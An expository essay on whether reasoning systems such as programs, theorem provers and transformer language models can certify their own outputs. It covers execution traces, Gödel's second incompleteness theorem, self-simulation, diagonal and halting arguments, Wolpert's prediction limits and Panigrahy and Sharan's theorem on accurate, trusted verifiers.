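# Whether a reasoning system can certify its own outputs without seeing the whole computation that produced them

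## What a reasoner can see of its own run, and what certifying an output means

Self-certification is when a reasoning system, such as an ordinary program, a theorem prover or a language model, tries to establish a claim about its own output. Logicians have worked on the subject since the 1930s, and language model researchers now study it by experiment. Both face the difficulty that a system with limited time and memory cannot observe every step of its own computation.

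Suppose a user asks a language model whether 3,599 is prime, and also asks what it will answer, whether that answer is right, and how it got it. The correct answer is no, since 59 × 61 = 3,599. A full reply includes a claim about the output ("I will answer no"), a claim about its correctness (3,599 is not prime) and a claim about its origin ("I noticed that the number is one less than 60 squared, and factored the difference"). It usually also assumes a fourth claim, that the procedure (the algorithm or trained network that produces the answers) generally gets such questions right.

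In a good system all four claims hold at once, so they are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. For example, a program that prints "no" for every number is predictable and is right about 3,599, but it is wrong about 3,593, which is prime. Different facts also settle each claim. The output settles a prediction of it, and the prediction is only of interest before the procedure has finished. Arithmetic alone settles whether the output is correct. The account of origin depends only on the run. If the program tried one divisor after another, the account based on 60 squared is false, although it would have made a good proof. The general claim covers inputs that nobody has tried, so a record of past successes does not settle it unless the record covers every input.

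Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, give the general claim a strict form. They call a system accurate if, on every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains. If the system is randomised, every answer it has a nonzero probability of giving must be correct. Accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since a system that always abstains is accurate. They define trust separately, saying that a group of people trusts a system if every member assumes it is accurate. People may not trust an accurate system because nobody has the tools to show that it is accurate, and they may trust an inaccurate one on incomplete evidence. Certification would entitle them to assume accuracy on the basis of the evidence.

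### When a claim counts as certified

Certification needs a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects the support offered for a claim. Complexity theorists require the checker to have completeness, which means that someone making a true claim can offer support the checker will accept, and soundness, which means that the checker rarely accepts a false claim. The soundness error is the highest probability with which it accepts a false claim. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A checker that accepts everything is complete, but its soundness error is 1. Rejecting everything brings the soundness error down to 0, but then no true claim can be certified.

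"Highest" in that definition covers all false claims and every way of arguing for them, including ways that break the rules. If the soundness error is low, the checker's decision therefore does not depend on the honesty or competence of whoever supplied the evidence. In the example, the pair 59 and 61 is a certificate, which is data attached to an output that lets a checker confirm a claim about it without a record of the run. The checker just has to multiply the two numbers. The pair certifies only that 3,599 is not prime. It does not show how the system found the factors or how it will do on the next number. A prime has no such pair, so a checker that could use only factor pairs would fail the completeness requirement for one of the two possible answers, "prime".

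Often a system can offer only its own statement, such as "I am confident that 3,599 is not prime," which gives a checker no factors to multiply. A listener can then judge it only by how often such statements from this system have turned out true. Somebody has to measure that frequency, and the measurement holds for cases like those measured. If the same procedure both produces the answer and checks it, the mistake behind a false answer may also cause the check to accept it.

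### The execution trace

The most complete evidence about a run is its execution trace, the full record of its steps. For a program that tries the divisors of 3,599 in order, starting from 2, the trace consists mainly of 58 divisions: 2 leaves a remainder of 1, 3 leaves 2, and so on up to 59, which leaves 0. Anyone can check that each line of the trace follows from the one before by the program's rules. Panigrahy and Sharan use traces this way in their proofs. They treat a trace as input to another program, which can check its validity and always finishes, because it only has to confirm that each step is one the system can take. A valid trace shows what the output was and how it arose, but showing that the output is correct also requires an argument that the procedure is right.

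An outside observer with enough storage can record a trace like this, but the system cannot completely record its own run, because recording a step takes at least one more step. If the program writes down each division, the writing becomes part of the trace, and recording that writing adds still more to record. If recording one step takes c steps, at most N/(1 + c) steps of an N-step run can go to the question itself, and the log covers only those. With c = 1, the log omits at least half of the run.

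Memory is the tighter limit. A machine with M bits of memory needs all M bits to store one snapshot of its own state, so in general it has no room for a second, yet a run of a thousand steps passes through 1,001 states. Recording only the changes between steps saves space, but that record still grows with the length of the run, while the memory stays fixed. A log can affect the system's answer only if the system reads it, and reading it adds steps to the run. No log contains the steps still to come, which are the ones that matter for a prediction.

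A deterministic procedure's program and input together give a short, complete description of its run, because they fix every step. But getting a particular step from this description requires running the program, and a procedure that runs a full copy of itself to learn its own output never finishes. A bounded reasoner always has only part of its trace, such as selected steps or a summary. Different kinds of systems vary a good deal in which part they have and which of the four claims they use it to support.

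### Formal theories, □A and Gödel's second theorem

The steps of a theorem prover are lines of a proof in a formal theory, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. An algorithm can therefore also decide whether a finite sequence of formulas is a proof. The standard example of such a theory is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern the successor, addition and multiplication of the natural numbers and allow proof by induction.

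A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof in it is no evidence that the statement is true.

The notation □A means "A is provable in the theory under discussion". Logicians can code formulas and proofs as numbers, so "there is a proof of A" becomes an arithmetic statement that a number with certain properties exists. A theory about numbers can therefore express, and sometimes prove, facts about its own proofs. A and □A are different statements. If A is about prime numbers, □A is about the existence of a derivation of A, and it does not supply that derivation. The sentence □A → A, "if A is provable, then A",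 expresses soundness for the single statement A. Let ⊥ stand for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The consistency of the theory is the sentence ¬□⊥, "no contradiction is provable". This is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so consistency amounts to soundness for one particular false statement.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns this sentence:

> If a formal theory T is consistent and contains a certain amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

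The standard proofs need only a modest amount of arithmetic, roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which is weaker than Peano arithmetic. The theorem therefore covers Peano arithmetic and also the much stronger set theory in which mathematicians usually work. It does not cover some useful theories, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, which is simple enough that an algorithm can decide every statement in it.

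The theorem concerns only proofs of T's consistency inside T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does not exclude a conclusive argument for T's consistency from other premises, and that for many theories such an argument is possible. Even a proof inside T would offer little assurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. If we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, no contradiction follows, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, so the axiom is false.

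Checking a theorem prover's finished proof, then, bears on whether that one output is correct, while consistency and soundness are properties of the prover's procedure in general.

### One run of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer turns the token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability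 to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process at the next position, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. For every position, the network computes two vectors, a key and a value, from that position's residual stream. The current position compares its own query vector with the keys of earlier positions and takes in their values in proportion to the match. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

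The execution trace of such a run is far larger than the answer it produces. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. At roughly one multiplication per active weight, a thousand-token answer takes about 49 trillion multiplications, while its text fits into about two kilobytes.

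### What a later position can read back

When the user asks how the model arrived at "no", the model replies at later positions than those at which it did the work. Those positions have access to the text so far, and to the stored keys and values of earlier positions, which they read layer by layer. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write down the two channels. Let h(i, ℓ) be the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, with L layers in all, p(i) the probabilities for the next token, and x(i + 1) the token that the software picks. Then information can travel like this:

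- by attention: h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ + 1), for any position j from i onwards
- through the text: h(i, L) → p(i) → x(i + 1) → h(i + 1, 0)

Attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose a 40-layer network has computed the factor 59 by the end of layer 30. Later positions can read it from their own layer 31 on, which leaves ten layers to use it. Their first 30 layers cannot access it, even though the network has already computed it. The result can reach those layers only through the text. If the model writes "59", the next position has the number from its first layer. A chain of thought, the intermediate text before a final answer, thus gives early layers results that they could not otherwise reach.

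Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) had already described the restriction and proposed an architecture without it in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. The restriction makes training parallel, although it looks wasteful. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that the whole text is available from the start in training, so the network can process all positions at once, one layer at a time. If the first layer at one position needed the last layer's output from the position before, each position would have to wait for the previous one. Under the restriction, processing a finished text in parallel involves the same calculation as producing it token by token.

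That equivalence makes it harder for a model to report which tokens it chose. The cache entries for a position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point, so they would be the same, apart from rounding, if the user had typed the same words in the same place. No entry marks a token as the model's own choice. At most, the computation at a later position could compare a token with the continuation that the activations just before it favoured.

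Much of the run never reaches the cache. Attention in the top layer reads the output of the layer below, so no later position reads the top layer's output. The model computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but only the chosen token goes forward, which Tirosh and colleagues put at about 17 bits at most for a vocabulary of 100,000. If the model gave "no" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.45, later positions can read "no" in the text but have no record of the 0.45, though they may be able to reconstruct something close to it from the lower layers. They also cannot read the activations of individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer network, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1,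 and the stream holds only the sum of what they wrote. The cache cannot recover the separate contributions, because its keys and values are fixed projections of the stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) uses this fact in a scheme that discards the keys and values and recomputes them when needed.

How much a model can read back is partly a question of cost, and designers have been cutting it. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes a model of 40 layers whose main store takes 890 bytes per token, a 437th of what the company's first model needed. Several of the savings bear directly on what is there to read:

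- For distant positions, the upper 20 layers take their keys and values from the output of layer 20. Layer-by-layer access remains only within a window of recent tokens. A factor that first appeared at layer 30 is thus beyond the direct reach of far later positions unless the model wrote it down.
- Most tokens of the user's prompt skip the full computation of the upper half, so for them there are hardly any upper-layer activations to read.
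- In the upper half, a layer consults only 512 selected entries of the main store at a time.
- When the software reuses the stored beginning of a conversation, it may rebuild the activations of the recent window by replaying a short stretch of text. The rebuilt numbers approximate those of the original run.

Tirosh and colleagues propose the opposite: an architecture that feeds the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely tokens into the next position along with the chosen token. The next position would then receive the 0.45 for "yes".

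None of these designs gives a model its own weights as data. The weights multiply the activations at every step, but attention reads only keys and values. A user could not paste the weights into the prompt either, because there are too many of them. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights and accepts a million tokens of text. The cache also contains no description of the computation. Each stored value is a list of numbers, with no label to show that the network was factoring 3,599 or which method it used. If the model says it noticed that 3,599 is one less than 60 squared, it has composed that sentence from the text so far, what it can infer from the stored activations, and what it learned in training about how people explain such answers.

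## A program that simulates itself to learn its own output

An ordinary program's code and input determine its whole run, so predicting its own output looks easy. Suppose a user asks a program P a yes-or-no question, and P tries to predict its answer by simulating a copy of itself. P runs for 1,000,000 steps, and simulating each step of the copy takes 10 steps. P spends its first 900,000 steps on the simulation, then gives the copy's answer if the simulation has reached one and "no" otherwise.

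In 900,000 steps, P simulates 90,000 steps of the copy. The copy is the same program, so it uses all 90,000 to simulate 9,000 steps of a second copy. The third copy runs for 900 steps, the fourth for 90 and the fifth for 9, which is too few to simulate even one step of a sixth. Each copy would write its answer only after its own step 900,000, and none comes near that, so P finds no answer and writes "no".

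To predict itself completely, a system would have to predict itself predicting itself, and so on without end. The philosopher Karl Popper discussed this regress in the mid-twentieth century. Svozil reports in *Undecidability everywhere?* that Popper called it the paradox of Tristram Shandy, after the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write down the first day of his life. The regress in P ends only because the steps run out.

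Giving P more steps for the simulation does not help. If P spends S steps on the simulation and takes c steps to simulate each step of the copy, it reaches step S/c of the copy, but the copy writes nothing until after step S. Even if c were 1, P would stop just short of the copy's answer. A faster computer finishes P sooner but does not change these step counts. A separate machine can simulate P's whole run because the machine's work is not part of that run. If the machine is 20 times as fast as P's computer and takes 10 steps to simulate each step of P, it finishes the simulation when P is halfway through.

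### A prediction without the run

P's answer is nonetheless easy to work out from its code:

1. P's simulation stops at step 90,000 of the copy, and the copy writes nothing before step 900,000, so P finds no answer.
2. When P finds no answer, it writes "no".

These two lines can replace a million steps because nearly everything P does has no effect on its output. Anyone who has the code and knows how many steps simulation takes can check them, so they certify that P will answer "no", though not that "no" is correct.

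P can use the argument too. Suppose a programmer adds an opening stage in which P checks the two lines against its own code and writes "I will answer no" to a log that no later stage reads. This delays the answer by perhaps a thousand steps in P and in every copy, but the argument still holds. P has then correctly predicted its own output long before producing it. P had too little time to simulate its own run to the end, but it can reason about its code without doing so.

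### Having one's own source code

Both methods require P to have its own code. Calude, Campbell and colleagues point out in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but it can contain a description of itself and run a simulation from that. P can obtain its code if it is made up of instructions and a stored text that lists those instructions. When P runs, it copies out the stored text twice, once as the instructions and once as the stored text, and the two copies together make up the whole program.

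Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this. For any computable method h of turning one program into another, there is a program e that computes the same thing as h(e). To get a program like P, let h(x) be the program "simulate x for 900,000 steps, repeat its answer if there is one, and otherwise answer no". By the theorem, some program e behaves this way towards its own code.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) works out in detail a construction in which the self-description adds only a fixed number of symbols to the program, however long the rest is. But Kleene's theorem does not give e's output any sooner. P has its complete code at step 0, and the answer still appears only after step 900,000. The theorem also assumes that a programmer builds the description in. Calude and colleagues note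 that a system cannot in general obtain one by inspecting itself. A language model that predicts its own answers has no such description to work from.

### When the output depends on the prediction

Changing P's last stage gives a new program, Q, which answers the opposite of whatever it has concluded about its own answer, or "no" if it has reached no conclusion. If Q relies on simulation, it reaches no conclusion and answers "no", as P did. An outsider can predict this with a version of the two-line argument. But any conclusion Q reaches about its answer before giving it is false, because Q then answers the opposite. If Q goes through the same argument and concludes that it will answer "no", it answers "yes".

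The two-line argument is valid for the outsider because it starts from the fact that Q reaches no conclusion, but Q makes that false by drawing one. Q could run the argument in its first thousand steps and have most of its budget left, so extra speed would not help. Cutting the connection between Q's conclusion and its answer would solve the problem. P, by contrast, only lacked the steps to see the end of a simulation, since its output never depended on a prediction.

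A program can correctly predict its own output even when that output depends on the prediction. For example, if a program adds 10 to half its prediction and outputs the result, a prediction of 20 is correct. If a program outputs the prediction itself, any prediction is correct, but only because the prediction determines the output. A correct prediction is impossible when every prediction produces an output that differs from it, as when a program predicts yes or no and then outputs the opposite.

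Such reversals have long featured in arguments about free will. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that if computable laws fixed everything, a person could in principle calculate what they were going to do and then do something else. He took this as a reason to think that the laws are not computable. Kurt Gödel, according to notes that Calude and colleagues quote, thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible and that a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it. He concluded that no mischievous person would ever learn it. For everyone else he saw no conflict between free will and knowing in advance what one will do, since "one does not deliberately do the opposite of what one wants." Q corresponds to Gödel's mischievous person and P to everyone else.

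### The diagonal argument

Q defeats only its own predictions. The diagonal argument turns the same reversal against every possible predictor. Svozil sets it out for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose there were a program PREDICT that took any program B and any input and always reported correctly whether B would halt on that input. A programmer could then use it to build a program A that works as follows:

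1. A reads the code of some program B.
2. A uses PREDICT to find out whether B halts when its input is B's own code.
3. If the report is "halts", A goes into an endless loop. If the report is "does not halt", A halts.

When A runs on its own code, B is A. If PREDICT reports that A halts on this input, A loops forever, and if PREDICT reports that A does not halt, A halts, so the report is wrong either way. The rest of A is routine to program, so PREDICT cannot exist.

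The diagonal argument takes its name from a table that Georg Cantor used to prove that the real numbers cannot be put in a list. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies the argument to what he calls deciders, which are programs, people or animals that answer yes or no to a problem. In his table, each row gives one decider's answers and each column is a problem.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
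|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **no** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives "no, yes, yes". This row differs from decider 1's row on problem 1, from decider 2's on problem 2 and from decider 3's on problem 3. In a complete table of all deciders, the reversed diagonal would differ from every row, so no decider could produce it. But with a general predictor, a program could produce it by looking up each diagonal entry and reversing it. Lloyd concludes that no general method can tell, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what that decision will be.

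He presents this as a precise form of two earlier suggestions. In 1950 Popper proposed that paradoxes like Gödel's could prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour, and in 1960 Donald MacKay traced free will to a logical indeterminacy in the choice itself.

### Prediction with a time limit

The halting argument allows programs to run for as long as they like. One objection is that this makes it irrelevant to a reasoner with a deadline, because a predictor can run the program until time is up and see what it has done. Lloyd accepts this objection and turns to a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns about how long such a prediction takes.

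Let T be an increasing function that sets the time limit. Number the deciders and the problems, and write |d| for the length of the number d in bits. A decider that misses its deadline counts as having answered no, just as P answers "no" when its simulation produces nothing. In Lloyd's example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the definitions are:

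- d_T(k) = d(k) if decider d answers problem k within T(|d| + |k|) steps, and 0 otherwise
- f(d, k) = d_T(k), which is the prediction task
- g(k) = 1 − f(k, k), which is the reversed diagonal

Suppose some program computes f within the time limit. Then a program can also compute g within the limit, since it only has to reverse one of f's answers, and the few extra steps do not affect the result. This program is a decider, so it has a number, which we can also call g. Because it finishes within the limit, its answer to problem g is f(g, g). By the definition of g, its answer is also 1 − f(g, g). A number that is either 0 or 1 cannot equal 1 minus itself, so no program computes f within the limit.

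The contradiction depends on the program having time to run its predictor and do the opposite, so it disappears when the predictor is slow enough. Suppose a predictor for f takes longer than T. The program for g has to run this predictor before it can reverse the result, so it exceeds its time limit and counts as having answered "no". The predictor can correctly report that "no", although its predictions may come too late to be useful.

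Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a program can compute g in time proportional to T². *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) cites a later, tighter result that a universal machine (one that can run any program) needs only a logarithmic factor more time than the programs it simulates. A general predictor therefore must take longer than some of the programs it predicts, but not necessarily much longer.

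Lloyd then has deciders answer questions about themselves. He gives each decider a second input, which can hold the description of any decider, including itself. If this input is empty, the decider works on the problem directly. Otherwise it simulates the decider described there. The diagonal entries of the new table are the cases in which a decider receives its own description, and the same argument shows that no method can compute all of these entries within T. Lloyd concludes that a decider is less efficient when it simulates itself than when it works on the problem directly.

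That is true of P, which takes ten steps for every step it simulates. But Lloyd overstates his result when he writes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the entire process. He proved only that any general method must *sometimes* take longer than the decider. P is one of the exceptions, because a two-line argument about its code can replace the simulation.

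Calude and colleagues derive a speed limit without any reversal. Take a universal computer U and one of its outputs, and let t be the shortest time in which U produces that output from any input. Suppose U could predict all of its own runs, meaning that for every run, another input gave the same output sooner. Then some input would produce the chosen output in less than t, which contradicts the definition of t. So any universal predictor is too slow to predict its own most efficient runs. They offer this as an answer to Penrose, arguing that even if the laws of nature were computable and deterministic, prediction by an algorithm would still be impossible.

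The argument is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that the fastest program for a single fixed output is always something like an instruction to print it. The runs that Calude and colleagues show to be unpredictable may therefore do little more than print. Their proof does not cover inefficient runs, so it does not apply to P, which takes a million steps to write one word.

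### Wolpert's theorem and a quantum version

In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, the physicist David Wolpert proves that no physical computer can predict itself. He defines a computer only by its possible inputs and outputs, not by its program or steps. Each output consists of a question and an answer. A computer can predict a system if, for every yes-or-no question about the system's answer, some input guarantees that the computer answers correctly. This counts as prediction even if the output misidentifies the question.

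The proof uses the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Whatever input the computer receives, "yes" is wrong because the computer did not answer no, and "no" is wrong because it did.

A similar argument shows that two computers cannot both predict each other if their inputs can be set independently. If they could, an experimenter could set the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is a contradiction. One computer can still predict the other, as a faster machine can predict P.

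Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* stresses that these limits hold for infinitely fast computers, and even for a computer that has the correct answer in its input from the start. The results can be this general because his definition of prediction requires a computer to get every question about its own answer right, including the one designed to make it wrong. By contrast, either answer to the question "Will your answer be yes?" is correct. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all questions, but a computer without that guarantee may still be right about nearly everything it will do.

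Wani and colleagues use this limit to design an experiment in which a programmable controller operates quantum equipment. The controller may include software that forecasts results. For any forecasting program with a fixed deadline, they construct an experiment whose controller runs that program on the experiment's own description, waits for the forecast, and then sets the equipment to produce the opposite result. The controller can obtain this description by Kleene's theorem. In the simplest version, a single photon passes through an interferometer, and the controller chooses between two phase settings to determine which of two detectors will register it. The light path has to be long enough for the controller to finish before the photon arrives. A forecaster that uses random numbers also fails, because the controller reacts to the forecast actually made.

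The forecast arrives on time and is wrong, so the experiment is a physical counterpart of Q. It does not depend essentially on quantum mechanics, and according to the paper, classical reversible computation would work in principle. The paper also says that the limit concerns the worst case, and that a forecaster may be accurate on almost all ordinary experiments. To prevent the failure, it proposes "Gödel-safe" architectures, in which the description of the current run cannot influence any setting that affects the run's result. The system may still log its analysis or use it for later runs, and it may react to its sensors. Existing systems for real-time quantum error correction already meet this condition, because their decoders work on measurement data and cannot access the program being run. P's log also meets it, because no later stage reads the log.

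### Which outputs remain predictable

Lloyd gives a good counterexample to the strongest reading of his theorem. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

The theorems allow this because they concern methods that must work for every decider. Any single decision can be predicted in this sense, because some trivial program prints the right answer, which for P is "no". Knowing which trivial program to trust is harder. It requires either a record of past behaviour, as at the restaurant, or an argument like the two lines about P. Löb's theorem limits some arguments of this kind, where programs prove things about each other.

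A predictor may also make mistakes or abstain. Lloyd notes that the diagonal argument extends to approximate methods. Any given algorithm must fail on some fraction of cases, but better algorithms can keep reducing that fraction. When a decider cannot tell what she will decide, she can honestly answer "I don't know".

The diagonal argument does not settle how often a shortcut exists. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to reach its nth state than to go through the earlier ones. He studied cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. In the simplest ones, a fixed rule determines each cell's colour in a new row from the colours of that cell and its two neighbours in the previous row. Starting from one black cell, computing the first n rows takes about n² applications of the rule. For rule 158, Zwirn and Delahaye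 describe a pattern that makes this unnecessary. If n is even, and 1 stands for black, row n is the block 1110 repeated n/2 times, followed by a 1. The middle cell of row 1,000,000 is therefore black, because 1,000,000 is divisible by 4. Finding its colour by simulation would take about a trillion applications of the rule.

They find no comparable pattern for rules 30 and 110, but do not prove that none exists. They show that a universal machine cannot be sped up by more than a small logarithmic factor across all the programs it simulates. Shortcuts must therefore come from particular features of a program, such as a regularity in its states, as with rule 158, or a large amount of work that does not affect the output, as with P.

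Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give another example of wasted work. Their machine computes an enormous prime number and then halts with an empty output, whatever its input. Anyone who recognises the machine from its description can predict the output at once. Discussing Lloyd, Krumm and Müller say that predicting an agent "typically" takes longer than the agent takes to decide. Lloyd's proof shows that every general prediction method has some cases where this happens, but not how common they are.

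Krumm and Müller also doubt that speed matters for free will. They imagine a cook named John Smith, who one morning makes an omelette because he has been thinking of his late wife. A computer in a locked safe simulates him from a scan taken the night before. It may finish before breakfast or long after, and they argue that this makes no difference to whether he chose freely. They care instead about whether the simulation had to contain counterparts of his thoughts to get the breakfast right. They conjecture that it usually would, and more generally that a universal machine that reproduces the outputs of all other programs must run some form of step-by-step simulation for most of them.

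They could not settle the conjecture, partly because it is hard to define what counts as a simulation. If the method for reading the simulated steps out of the machine may do substantial computation itself, then even a clock that only counts upwards simulates every program, because the method can take the count and run the program for that many steps. If the method has to be simple, it can miss a real simulation. They describe a machine that simulates every program faithfully but keeps almost all of the simulated memory encrypted, decrypting only the cells it needs at the moment. Its predictions are correct and it retraces the program's steps, but an observer with the full record of its run could not easily read those steps from it.

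## A program verifier asked about a program built from its own runs

A program verifier reads the code of other programs and reports whether they have some property, such as always halting. The halting argument shows that no verifier can answer correctly about every program, but a verifier can avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan ask what such a verifier, V, has to leave unanswered. For each program, V answers "well-behaved" (the program halts on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". As before, V is accurate if it never gives a wrong verdict, and people trust V if they assume that it is accurate.

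A third definition compares V with people. V is a human-level reasoner if it has a nonzero chance of solving every case for which some human has a provably correct solution. V fails this standard if there is a single such case it has no chance of solving, however many harder ones it solves. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no verifier can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. For any accurate V, they construct a program that V cannot certify but anyone who trusts V can.

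### The simple version

Suppose that V always finishes and uses no randomness. The program D works as follows:

1. D runs V on D's own code.
2. If V answers "well-behaved", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If V gives any other answer, D returns 0 and halts.

This is the diagonal argument with V in place of PREDICT, except that V can also return "don't know". If V returns "well-behaved", D loops, and if V returns "not well-behaved", D halts, so V is wrong either way. An accurate V therefore returns "don't know", and D halts. So D is well-behaved, and anyone who assumes that V is accurate can prove it with this short argument.

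### The version with traces

A real verifier might run forever on some programs. If V never finishes on D's code, D never gets past its first line. V is still accurate, because it has output nothing false, but D is not well-behaved. Assuming only that V is accurate does not rule this out, so the proof fails.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the problem with a program that never runs V. It takes an execution trace of V as input and checks it, which always ends even where running V would not. The new program, E, takes a program B and a text t:

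1. E checks whether t is a valid trace of V running on B. If not, E halts.
2. E checks whether the trace ends in the verdict "well-behaved". If not, E returns 0 and halts.
3. E checks whether the pair (B, t) has the right format to be an input for B. If not, E halts.
4. E runs B on (B, t) and returns B's output with the word "Not" in front.

One of the two lemmas the proof needs is that E is well-behaved if V is accurate. The checks in lines 1 to 3 always end, so only line 4 could run forever. E reaches line 4 only if t is a valid record of V declaring B well-behaved. Since V is accurate, B then halts on every input, including (B, t), so line 4 ends too, and it no longer matters whether V always finishes.

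The other lemma is that V never answers "well-behaved" about E. Suppose it did, and let t be the trace of that run. If E is given the input (E, t), the trace passes every check, so E reaches line 4, where it runs E on (E, t) and puts "Not" in front of the output. But E on (E, t) is the run already under way. If its output were 0, it would also be "Not 0", and a deterministic program cannot have two outputs for one input.

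Panigrahy and Sharan state this second lemma for every V, but it holds only if V is accurate. The run on (E, t) may have no output, because each copy of E can start another in line 4 without ever returning. In that case, no outputs contradict each other. V's verdict is false because E doesn't halt, but an inaccurate V could still give it. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes V is accurate.

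Randomness does not help V. If V had even a one-in-a-billion chance of answering "well-behaved" about E, some sequence of random choices would lead to that answer, and the trace of that run could serve as t. The proof also applies to any system that a program can specify, including a language model.

### Why V cannot use the user's assumption

V could follow the proof of the first lemma as well as any user. The lemma, "if V is accurate, E is well-behaved", is true, and V could print it without harm. The user then assumes that V is accurate and concludes that E is well-behaved. If V drew the same conclusion, it would answer "well-behaved" about E. E would never halt on the trace of that run, so V's answer would make the assumption false. The user can safely draw the conclusion because E examines V's runs, not the user's reasoning.

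The user's assumption that V is accurate also cannot rest on a proof that V could find. Suppose V searches through all proofs in some formal theory and answers "well-behaved" when it finds a proof that the program is well-behaved. If the theory proved that V is accurate, it would also prove that E is well-behaved, by the first lemma. V would find this proof, answer "well-behaved" and be wrong. So if V is accurate, its theory does not prove that V is accurate. This is close to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The user needs other grounds for the assumption, such as a proof in a stronger theory or V's record on other programs.

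A second verifier, W, could take the user's place. W can certify E if its designers build in the assumption that V is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan consider such extensions and reply that applying the same construction to W's traces gives a new program that W cannot certify.

### Deadlines and probabilities

The result also has a time-limited version. For a limit of T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs V to check whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If V outputs "no", the program halts at once. Otherwise it loops forever. The program can halt only after V outputs "no", so if V is accurate, the program does not halt within T steps. The length of this proof does not depend on T.

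V cannot give that answer early. Apart from running V, the program needs only a fixed number of steps, c. If T is 1,000,000 and c is 100, an answer from V before step 999,900 would let the program halt within the limit, making the answer false. An accurate V that stops before then has to output "don't know". If V takes longer, it can answer correctly, because the program then halts after the limit.

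Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that V never be wrong. Let V be random, and let p be the probability that it answers "halts" about a given program. They call V calibrated if, whenever p is above 0, the program's probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". V must always finish, and it may still abstain. Their program R runs V on R's own code many times, until a statistical test decides whether V answers "halts" more or less than half the time. If the test says more, R loops forever. If it says less, R halts. The test is wrong at most 1% of the time, so for each p:

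- If p is above 0.5, R halts with probability at most 0.01, far below p.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the test ends with probability at most 0.1, so R halts with at most that probability, again too low.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, R halts with probability at least 0.99, far above p.

A calibrated V therefore never answers "halts" about R, so R halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that V always abstains, but their proof does not rule out V answering "does not halt" in a tenth of its runs, since R's probability of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.1.

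Panigrahy and Sharan also define calibration more strictly than usual. Usually, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Panigrahy and Sharan require a match on every program, so a verifier that misjudged only R would fail, although its overall record would hardly change.

### How much the missing answer matters

Hardly anyone needs to know whether E halts, so V's users lose almost nothing when V abstains on it, and V may still be able to certify the programs they actually write. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call their own verifier may not be far-fetched once systems have general-purpose abilities. That seems right, but such a call causes a problem only when the program then does the opposite of what the verifier concluded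 about it.

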